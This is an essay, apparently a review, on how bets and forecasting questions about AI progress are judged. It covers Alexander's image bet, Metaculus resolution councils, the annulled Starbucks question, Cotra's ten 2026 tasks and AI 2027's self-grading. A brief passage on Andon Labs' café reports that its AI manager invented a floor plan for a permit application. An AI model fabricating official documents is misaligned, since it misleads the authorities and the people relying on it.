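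| **Total** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, published in September 2022, Alexander announced that he had already won. Google's Imagen had drawn a robot in a small hat, which he accepted as a farmer because the switch to robots had made the prompt harder. In the same post he rejected DALL-E 2's farmer for standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. Either ruling is defensible, but he was stricter with DALL-E 2, which could not win him the bet, than with Imagen, which could. He did enforce the ten-image limit. Google's Parti passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, which he did not count.

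Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI offered to have his staff judge the images. Surge AI showed each image to ten raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five over the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or was not attached to the animal. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Counting the llama as a success would have raised the total only to two, so the tie didn't affect the result. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

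Surge also asked people to guess the prompt from the image. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. This check is useful because a judge who has read the prompt may see a bell in a vague shape. But it can be too strict, since people leave out details they don't find important.

Metaculus' question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) required a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets. In January 2024 Surge AI had five raters judge new images. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed, and DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts, one fewer than it needed. One angry forecaster asked "Are you kidding me?", and another called Chen an asshole.

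Their anger is understandable, because the result was close. Surge thought two of the astronaut pictures nearly passed, so it asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. They said the fox in one picture was floating beside the astronaut, and they took the supposed lipstick in the other for a cherry or a tongue. Luck also mattered, since a generator that gets a prompt right 10% of the time still fails all ten attempts 35% of the time. Another batch might have produced a good fox. But the forecasters had agreed to predict Chen's verdict, and his raters had already been much stricter than Alexander in 2022.

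In December 2024 Alexander thought that Imagen 3 had passed three prompts. He could not reach Chen to confirm this, so without a judge he let the bet run to its deadline. On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the pictures with GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander later felt that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

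### What counts as a red basketball

The colour of the ball caused trouble in all three years. In 2022 Surge's raters thought most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. In 2024 the ball's colour was the most common fault in the farmer pictures, and only two of the ten passed. In 2025 Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. He was relying on colour constancy, people's tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes.

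The bettors could have defined red by pixel colour values, but a red ball in yellow light might then fail even though everyone sees it as red. That definition also wouldn't settle what counts as "farmer", "holding" or "in a cathedral". The prompt has about seven details: the pixel art, the farmer, the cathedral, being inside it, holding, the colour and the basketball. Every detail must be correct, so slight differences in strictness can change the verdict. If a judge has an independent 90% chance of accepting each detail in a borderline picture, the picture has only a 48% chance of passing.

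Basketballs are usually orange, so a generator that ignores the word "red" will draw an orange one. Given the purpose of the bet, strictness therefore matters when the ball is orange in a normally coloured picture, because that is evidence that the generator didn't follow the prompt. A yellow tint over the whole picture isn't such evidence, so Gwern's ruling is reasonable.

### Seven kinds of judge

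| Who decides | Cost | Likely bias | If the judge drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster or the question's author | Minutes | Towards their own forecast | Nobody can rule unless a platform steps in |
| The two bettors | Very little if they agree | Each towards their own side | The bet stalls or goes to an arbiter |
| A named judge | Hours or days | The judge's own taste and strictness | The question stalls without a named substitute |
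| A panel with wide discretion | The most, possibly weeks for several people | Views that the members share | The others continue, but may tie |
| Platform staff | About 15 minutes per question at Metaculus | Towards the literal wording and easily checked sources | A colleague takes over |
| A vote of token holders | Little for each voter | Voters' own bets | Other holders vote |
| The developer's own statement | Almost nothing | Towards announcing successes and playing down dangers | The question stays open, or somebody annuls it |

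**Forecasters and authors** can limit their own bias by not betting or by seeking outside verdicts. One Manifold author promised not to trade on *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* because, without a published test, the question would resolve to that author's own estimate of whether existing AI could do it. Ajeya Cotra asked two AI models for verdicts on her tasks. But an author can lose interest, and traders asked Manifold's moderators to settle *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* after more than three months without activity from its author.

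When two bettors agree on a result, their verdict is good evidence because one of them is admitting a loss. Barnett's concession to Tomás B. was convincing for this reason. The verdict is weaker evidence if either bettor can declare the result alone, because the loser no longer has to agree. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had such a rule. A yes required only that Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, who had bet against each other, acknowledge the success.

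Bettors can also find that they never agreed on what the terms meant. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and that an arbiter had to settle the dispute. Bettors can agree on an arbiter more easily at the start, when neither side knows whom a particular arbiter will favour.

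Panels reduce the effect of individual errors. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Extra members don't help if they all misunderstand the task in the same way. Marcus and Brundage's bet relies on a panel with wide discretion, and Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question settles disputes by a three-person vote. Panels can also balance interests, as some do in finance. Lockwood, a political scientist, describes the committees that decide whether a borrower's default triggers payments on credit derivatives, a form of insurance against default. Banks from both the buying and the selling side have seats.

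The rival betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi disagreed on how to settle bets on *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2025. People had bet $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi, and the magazine chose the "Architects of AI", which nobody had listed. Neither site paid out on "AI". Kalshi's staff decided to pay people who had bet on Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote of people who hold a particular cryptocurrency token, and they decided against paying the bets on Huang. Kalshi, according to Lockwood, has no formal system for disputes.

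A token vote is a poor way to judge a legal brief, because buying tokens requires no legal knowledge and a voter may have money on the outcome. Platform staff are more suitable, but according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The 200 readings in the short-story test above would take about 133 hours. Someone else would have to run the test and publish a report that the staff could check quickly.

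The rules should also specify which version of a published result counts. *All Precedents*, a guide to Polymarket's past rulings, gives the example of NASCAR races, where officials may change the initial results after reviews and penalties. Published AI scores also change, as Epoch AI's OSWorld result did.

A developer's statement is easy to obtain as evidence, but the developer usually wants a particular answer. Question writers should therefore distinguish between "Will OpenAI announce that its system can plan a party?" and "Can the system plan a party?" Only the first is easy to check, and a developer can stop making the statement that a question relies on. OpenAI did this when it dropped its persuasion rating, which left Sage without an answer.

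### Resolution councils

A resolution council is a group of experts who give an agreed verdict on questions that need judgement. The AI Forecasting Dictionary set up a trial council of volunteer AI researchers, which any forecasting project could use. One of its purposes was to settle questions about tasks that nobody had tried, such as whether the methods of 2020 could have produced a program that learned superhuman Othello purely by playing itself.

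Metaculus now assigns councils to questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. A council has one or more members, who are named in the question's criteria. Metaculus may replace any member who becomes unavailable, a rule that would have helped Alexander in December 2024.

Forecasters can also word questions for a council that doesn't yet exist. In *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, Sempere often asks for a "resolution council's best estimate". One example is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council would have to estimate it from the available evidence. Sempere sees less use for a council on the risk that a large training run would cause human extinction, because the council's members might know no more than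 the forecasters.

Whether AI can plan a party is a better subject for a council. By the deadline its members would have product records, test results and perhaps a real party to examine, none of which the forecasters had. The main drawback is that forecasters must predict the council's strictness as well as AI's progress. If a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of deserving a yes, and expects the council to reject a quarter of deserving cases, she should forecast 60% (assuming it never approves an undeserving one). The council could reduce this uncertainty by publishing verdicts on a few sample party plans, including a borderline one, before forecasting begins.

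### The annulled Starbucks question

On 10 January 2025, Metaculus opened *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) for its yearly contest with Astral Codex Ten. The question was whether they could do this through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. About 1,300 people took part, and the forecast was 75%. Metaculus then annulled the question, with a resolution date of 30 January.

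Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criteria are inadequate or a key assumption has failed. The likeliest trigger was OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI released it to its highest-paying American subscribers on 23 January, a week before the resolution date. An agent that can use almost any shopping site can probably order a coffee, even though Starbucks has built nothing for it. If the question's author expected a partnership between Starbucks and an AI company, Operator would satisfy the words "be able to order" without being what the author meant. This is an inference from the dates, but it fits a forecaster's complaint in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, which called the question a favourite and blamed missing "carve-outs and caveats".

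The word "order" would also have caused trouble later. Fortune (2026) reports that Starbucks' app inside ChatGPT doesn't let users make a purchase there. Someone could choose a drink in ChatGPT and pay elsewhere, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that counted as ordering through an AI interface. A clearer question would require the AI to choose the items, enter the address and submit the order after one instruction, with the customer only approving the payment. It would also state whether general web agents count.

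Another reader had the same difficulty with a 2026 contest question about an AI-created song. The reader had not seen the detailed criteria and gave estimates from 5% to 80%, depending on whether the song would still count if it had human-written music, human-edited lyrics or only a few AI-made loops. This question's page did contain criteria, and someone posted a link to them.

### How often questions resolve cleanly

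The Starbucks question was probably the only one in its contest without a definite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* gives the total as 33 questions, and Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports that 32 had a definite answer.

An older tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, consisted entirely of questions about AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 had deadlines more than six years away, so they can't all be counted as failures. The questions were about benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic figures, so even if every one had resolved unambiguously, that would reveal little about judging parties or legal briefs.

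The most detailed recent figures come from Bosse and colleagues, whose AI system wrote 14,073 candidate questions from news articles and company forecasts, then rejected almost nine in ten for being vague, trivial or hard to resolve. In January 2026 another AI system resolved the remaining 1,499, and an expert checked a random 100 of them. The expert thought three should have been annulled, so the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were usable. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

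The comparison makes the AI system look somewhat better than it is. Other experts who read 149 of its questions in advance judged 12, or 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Ambiguous questions often resolve without trouble because the outcome turns out to be clear. Also, with only 100 questions checked, the true annulment rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

### Whether AI could settle task questions

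The automated resolver consisted of three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. Of the 100 checked questions, it got two wrong and answered two others that it should have annulled. The researchers estimate its accuracy at about 95%. Roughly 71% of the questions resolved as no, so a resolver that always answered "no" would have been right about that often.

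The resolver got two of the 97 sound questions wrong, but it missed two of the three flawed questions that needed annulment. If those rates held for a set of task questions in which 20% were flawed, its error rate would be about 15%. Three flawed questions are far too few for a precise estimate, but the weakness matters because practical tasks are harder to define than bond yields. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

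The topics were also quite different, including regulation, court cases, markets, wars and hurricanes, where an official body or a newspaper usually records the result. The resolver had the most trouble proving that something had *not* happened when it would not have been widely reported. For example, it could not reliably tell from search results whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list. An AI-planned birthday party is even less likely to leave a public record.

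Gemini also tended to accept search snippets at face value. If a company announces that its product "plans your child's party from start to finish", a careless resolver could treat the advertisement as proof. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But judging whether a task was done well is much harder than looking up someone else's verdict, and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far too lenient on freelance work.

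The 95% accuracy would therefore probably carry over to one part of a task question, checking whether a named organisation has published a result above a stated threshold. It would not carry over to judging the party itself or applying a feasibility clause. The time people need also differs between these parts. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, with AI assistance, to check a factual answer.

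AI may still take over much of the routine work. Forecasters on a Metaculus (2023) question give a 71% chance that AI will resolve the site's yes-or-no questions by 2030. If it does, staff could spend more time on the disputed ones.

### Strict wording or evident intent

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. The written text is the only thing all forecasters share, so a judge who departs from it penalises those who read it carefully. After the 2020 elections, Democrats controlled the US Senate with 50 seats and the vice president's deciding vote. Metaculus still resolved a question about a Democratic majority as no, because the criteria required 51 seats. Many people would have said that the Democrats had a majority, but forecasters who noticed the 51-seat requirement deserved to benefit from it.

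Intent can also be hard to establish, particularly in a bet, because two people write it. Alexander wanted to show that ordinary progress would fix compositionality, while Vitor wanted to show that fixing it required something new. If Gwern had ruled by intent, he would have had to choose between their purposes or invent a shared one. A judge's view of the intent may also shift with the result he hopes for, so forecasters would have to predict how he will interpret the question as well as how the technology will develop.

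Literal readings, however, can be absurd. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Taken literally, the question already resolves to yes because of the 1945 bombings, but it is clearly about a new detonation. Similarly, an AI planning a party for 20 children could meet a question's rules on allergies and cost by serving plain rice. Parents would reject the plan, so a forecast that counted it as a success would be useless to them.

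Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* involved a milder conflict. The question was about AI operating a computer by clicking and typing like a person. Its creator resolved it as no but disliked the result, because the main obstacle was the creator's own connection to the AI. Someone could probably have made it work by adding a voice interface to an existing Claude demonstration. One trader replied that building special tools would have been against the spirit of the question. The creator offered refunds to people who had read the question differently, which was generous but would hardly be possible with millions of dollars at stake. A rule against custom code was added to the criteria on 1 February 2025, a month after the deadline.

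Strict wording is fairer when money or a forecaster's score depends on the result, but intent matters more to a researcher or a parent who wants to know what AI can do. An author can serve both by publishing the official answer alongside the judges' opinion on whether AI has the ability. For the computer question, these would have been "no" and "probably, with some extra software".

Asking several overlapping questions, like Tetlock's clusters, can also reduce the conflict, because an odd ruling on one question would do less damage. For party planning, a question writer might ask whether AI can plan a party alone, whether it can do so with a parent's corrections, and whether 1,000 families have paid for the service. Sempere (2023) warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that overlapping questions cost more and can be dull to forecast.

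If there is only one question, the author can decide the order of authority in advance:

> The answer follows the written criteria wherever they are clear, even if the result seems odd. Where they are unclear, three judges choose the reading that best fits the question's purpose, which is to find out whether a parent could hand over the planning of an ordinary birthday party. The judges do not know who has bet on which side. The author may publish clarifications until the halfway date. If a judge is unavailable for 30 days, the next person on a named list takes over. If no two judges agree on a reading, the question is annulled.

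Plain rice would still pass under this clause if the criteria covered only allergies and cost. Before the question opens, an author who wants to exclude it should add that most of the guests must eat the food.

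## Ten tasks for 2026 and how they were scored

Ajeya Cotra published a list of ten tasks, including the birthday party and the Pokémon game, in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026. The list has five categories, each with an easier and a harder task. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one, so she expected it to do roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder. Where a test would cost too much, she planned to rely on friends who understand current AI well.

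On 13 August she scored all ten, five months early, and Planned Obsolescence published her reasons:

| Task | January odds | Verdict in August | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games:** play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Claude models finished two Pokémon games in May and June |
| **Games:** win *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done | AI agents won at the lowest difficulty but not two levels higher |
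| **Logistics:** organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | Every part seems possible, but she knew of no case |
| **Logistics:** organise a typical wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Far from done | She would have heard of one, and agents lack the reliability and judgement |
| **Video:** make a four-minute video with two or more characters, a fairly coherent plot and no glaring visual faults | 80% | Not yet, but close | The best examples were of simpler scenes |
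| **Video:** make a film of over ten minutes that she can't easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December | Much of the difficulty may lie in the four-minute video |
| **Game design:** make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell on Steam, an online games shop | 80% | Probably done | Steam sells games that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made |
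| **Game design:** make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | 20% | Not done | Both AI models she consulted agreed |
| **Mathematics:** solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Several AI systems got full marks |
| **Mathematics:** write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science | 20% | Ambiguous | AI had the proofs but perhaps couldn't explain them |

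Cotra calls a prediction "falsified" once AI has done the task, even if she had given AI an 80% chance of doing it. This is confusing, because success in that case supports her forecast.

The Olympiad task was the easiest to score. In 2025, AI models won gold medals but all failed problem 6, usually the hardest of the six. In July 2026, several systems scored 42 out of 42, so nobody had to decide which problem was the hardest.

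*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game with difficulty settings called Ascension levels, was almost as clear. Agents in a project called Agentic STS won six of ten runs at Ascension 0 and none of 21 at Ascension 2. They fell short even though their harness seems to have been built specially for the game, while Cotra's rules allow only a generic one. Epoch AI had better results with the first *Slay the Spire*, but Cotra understood that the score was still far below a top player's. She had chosen the sequel because models have probably memorised more about the older game.

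### The cases that were hard to judge

Cotra wrote that organising the party feels as if it "should be super easy right now". The organiser has to find a date that suits the guests of honour, send an invitation, track replies, order food, a cake and decorations on the right theme, stay within budget, and meet the guests' dietary needs. AI agents can do each of these tasks separately, but no public example shows a parent handing over the whole job. A case where the parent approves every order and corrects the guest list would not count.

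The parts also depend on each other. If a family replies late and mentions a nut allergy, the organiser may have to change the cake, the amount of food and the budget. Cotra leaned towards "not done" but chose "unclear" because extra set-up and money might be enough. However, her own budget rule supported "not done".

Whether AI had completed the mathematics paper task depended on whether it was scored by Cotra's wording or by her intention. By August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra announced on X that AI had done the task. Several people replied that AI could not explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. Her wording supports their objection, because she had asked for a publishable paper and referees also judge whether they can follow the argument. But she had mostly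 been thinking of the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten in spirit. She added that AI's writing was still so poor that the task might still be undone at the end of the year.

Cotra both wrote and judged the question, so she could report what she had meant. An outside judge would have had only the sentence about a paper to go on. Two separate questions would have avoided the problem, one about proving a result that a top journal would want and the other about writing it up without human help.

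It is unclear how much human involvement the visual novels needed. A developer can truthfully advertise a game as AI-made after weeks of rejecting drafts and asking for changes, while Cotra allowed only one paragraph of instructions. She suspected that most of the games on Steam had needed more than that. She still thought someone with a good general-purpose agent could probably produce a game that met her strict criteria, so her "probably done" is an estimate of what AI could do, and no game is known to have met the criteria. Someone could have tested this directly and fairly easily by giving an agent the paragraph, playing the resulting game for two hours and comparing it with a few bad games that have at least dozens of buyers.

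For the AI's long film to meet the standard, Cotra, who says she is not a film buff, must find it hard to distinguish from the kind that festivals accept. The standard doesn't specify how she should make the comparison. If she knows that a film is AI-made, she will look for faults that she would overlook in a student's work. She may also get better at spotting AI video as she sees more of it, which would make the task harder in December than in January. She could reduce both problems by watching ten festival films and ten AI films in random order and guessing the source of each. If she guessed at random, she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would show that she could tell them apart.

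### Two AI models as assistants

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They agreed that the easier game-design task was probably done and that the harder one was not. Only Fable scored the party task as a probable yes.

Fable also first rated the four-minute video as something AI had already made. Several start-ups seemed to sell exactly that. But when Cotra asked the models for the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, which need much less coherence than two characters and a plot. This changed the verdict, which would otherwise have been recorded as another success. Fable gave the more generous verdict of the two in both cases, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

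Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have each played the game. Both models relied largely on what they could find online, so one misleading advertisement could have led both to the same wrong answer. Fable also had a possible conflict of interest, because one of the Pokémon runs was by a Fable model. The comparison was also uneven, because a payment problem left Sol on its "Instant" setting for part of the conversation, while Fable ran on "High" throughout.

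Cotra made the final decisions herself and overruled the models when she was not convinced. Planned Obsolescence links to her full conversations with both models, so readers can check what she asked and what evidence she received.

### Faults in the design

Cotra decided in August that she had set the two video thresholds too close together. In January she had given AI an 80% chance of making the short video and a 20% chance of making the long film. The film is more or less a stricter version of the video, so AI can hardly make the film without being able to make the video. The chance of the film, given that AI can make the video, is therefore 20% divided by 80%, or 25%. That is too low if most of the difficulty is in making four coherent minutes. The same 25% is reasonable for organising a wedding, given that AI can organise a party, because a wedding adds a venue, several suppliers and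 five times as many guests.

She also acknowledged that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. But several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI. They expected less than she did, so the results by August exceeded their expectations by even more than hers.

The wording of one task differs between the two posts. In the January text on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI has to match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*. The version Cotra quoted in August compares the AI with a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier standard because top players keep improving for much longer than that. The difference didn't affect the verdict because AI failed by either standard, but it could have in a closer case.

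A further weakness is that every task has the same deadline. Cotra gave the chance that AI would do each task by 31 December, but she did not give a median date for each one. Without those dates, it is difficult to say how much earlier than she expected a success came.

### The 24-hour forecast

In the same January post, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest reported time horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. She gave a 20% chance of a horizon below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. To reach 24 hours, the horizon had to double 2.3 times in eleven and a half months, or about once every five months. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster.

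METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, already accounted for more than half of that growth, so one more doubling in ten months would be enough. In her March revision in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra relied more on the individual tasks because she thought the estimate was too uncertain to take literally. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. That would be 4.4 doublings from the January level, nearly twice as many as she had first forecast.

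The horizon was hard to measure. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, explained that METR's 16-hour limit on reliable measurements still applied in September because the best models could do almost all of the long tasks available. METR also notes that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited. A forecast of the longest *reported* horizon is therefore partly a forecast of how quickly METR's staff can write harder tasks. They added much longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

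The Information reported a time horizon of a working week for the newest models. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the horizon has doubled about three times since January. That is a third more doublings than Cotra first forecast, but well short of her guess in March.

Cotra also questioned whether human working time still measures difficulty when tasks take weeks. Several people can divide up a month-long software project, whereas they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. A very long project may therefore be a collection of shorter tasks, just as a test of 100 simple sums is 100 half-minute tasks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

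She doubted this would work completely. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding might take two months.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 lists scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score therefore reached 169 in 232 days instead of 351, about 50% faster than she forecast.

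### Whether milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster

By August, Cotra thought mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, games and game design a little ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she felt AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't say how she got those figures, and the ten verdicts can't confirm them.

A rough calculation shows why. By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecast and the deadline had passed. She expected AI to do five of the ten tasks by the deadline, so if she expected steady progress, she should have expected three by August. If AI was progressing 50% faster than she thought, it should already have done about 4.5 tasks, the number she expected by late November. If it was progressing 30% faster, it should have done 3.9.

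She judged two tasks to be clear successes, one a probable success and two unclear or ambiguous. A strict judge would count two tasks as done and conclude that AI was behind schedule, while a generous one would count five and conclude that it was more than 50% ahead.

Even if every verdict were certain, luck would typically move the count by about 1.3 tasks, which is nearly the whole difference between "on schedule" and "50% faster". This assumes the tasks are independent, and a shared cause would make the count vary more. The Olympiad result also can't show that AI reached the required ability early, because the competition takes place in July. AI could not have solved the 2026 problems in March, and no result was due in December.

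The verdicts are better evidence about the separate categories. In mathematics, AI had achieved the 80% task and arguably the 20% one, while in logistics it had clearly achieved neither. That contrast holds however the visual novel is judged. The index also supports Cotra's figure for overall speed, although it measures benchmark scores and the key result came after her post.

The final results will be only weak evidence of whether 80% was right. If AI had an independent 80% chance at each of the five easier tasks, it would do at least four of them 74% of the time. If the true chance was 60%, it would still do so 34% of the time. Four or five successes would therefore favour her 80% over 60% by only about two to one.

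### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, faced a similar problem with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated a pace, where 1 means AI progressed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

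| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | Two different projections | 0.66 or 1.04 of the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the group's originally published graph contained an error. Progress was far behind the line on that graph but slightly ahead of a typical projection from the group's model. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered a less direct sign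 of progress.

One low grade came mostly from the scenario overestimating how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. The group later lowered its estimate for that date, partly because of a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. In the comments on AI Futures Project, a member of the group said the grade was arguably unfairly harsh, because there had been real progress during the year.

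The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these grades depend more on its own interpretation. It admitted that the leading companies were closer together than in the scenario, zero to two months apart instead of three to nine. One reader, who had imagined daily or weekly retraining, objected to the claim that companies now update their models "frequently", a word the scenario had never defined. Another asked how predictions about a fictional model called Agent-1 could be mostly correct when no real model had the time horizon that the published graph seemed to give it. Cotra's specific tasks leave less room for such disputes, although "decent" and "somewhat coherent" are still open to interpretation.

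The paces of 65% for *AI 2027* and 130% to 150% for Cotra are compatible because the two grades cover different years and the forecasts set very different standards. At the pace of *AI 2027*, a typical projection reached an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours at 50% success. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, that equals a little over four hours at 80%. AI could therefore do several times better than Cotra expected and still be far behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

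The grade of 65% soon became outdated too. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

By the autumn, many others shared Cotra's sense that progress was faster than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

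Results from everyday work support that view less. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete in the company's own research, at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's data implied. This fits Cotra's own verdicts that mathematics was furthest ahead and logistics was not ahead at all.

### What has changed since August

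Cotra does not appear to have published new scores as of early December 2026. The evidence has changed most for the mathematics paper. OpenAI's 90 solutions from October, which Mowshowitz described, show that AI can produce mathematics of the necessary quality. The paper in the bet that Daniel Litt conceded is also very close to Cotra's task, so yes is now the more natural verdict, unless she requires proof that nobody helped with the writing.

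There is still no well-documented example of AI managing the party task. If Cotra confirms that AI has completed the visual novel and the paper, and AI manages either the party or the four-minute video by 31 December, it will have completed four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, as she expected in January.

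## Thresholds based on whole jobs or economic results

A list of ten tasks may not represent the rest of the work. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could replace a worker, or even a company's whole staff. A job includes the links between tasks and things nobody thinks to list, such as noticing that a supplier has stopped answering. The disadvantage is that employers rarely dismiss people just to test whether AI can replace them, so replacement usually remains hypothetical.

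AI can do very well on separate tasks and still fail at a job made up of them. In July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI graders on GDPval preferred the human expert's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the same model completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

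The company Andon Labs has gone further and put AI in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona found an electricity supplier and managed two baristas through a chat program. Mona also missed some deadlines for ordering food, invented a floor plan for a permit application, and bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no way to cook them. Few task lists would have tested for a mistake like the egg order. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

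A bank balance is easy to check, but it is a noisy measure of a manager's ability. Most new cafés run by people also close, and rent was the main reason Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco lost about $30,000 in three months. A fairer test would give several human managers similar premises and the same starting money as the AI.

### Dismissing the staff

Forecasters ask about AI research more than any other job, because AI that could do it might speed up its own development. In her January 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defined near-full automation of this work by imagining that the leading AI company on 31 December 2026 dismissed all its technical staff. The work would count as nearly automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks would then slow by less than 25%, a figure she called fairly arbitrary. She gave near-full automation by that date a 10% chance,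 and thought that at the time of writing progress would almost stop without the staff.

In August Planned Obsolescence introduced a second threshold, "parity", which AI reaches when the leading company would be better off dismissing all its technical staff than giving up its AI agents. Near-full automation requires that a company would keep more than 75% of its current pace without its staff, while parity requires only that it would keep more of its pace without its staff than without AI. Cotra expects AI to reach both thresholds at about the same time.

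In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If those shares simply add up, Anthropic without AI would progress at 1.2 times its old pace, which is 60% of its current one. Parity would then require AI alone to keep up 60% of the current pace. If AI later raised the pace to four times the old one, and people alone could still manage only 1.2 times, parity would require only 30%. Parity therefore gets easier to reach as people come to depend more on AI, while the threshold for near-full automation stays at 75%.

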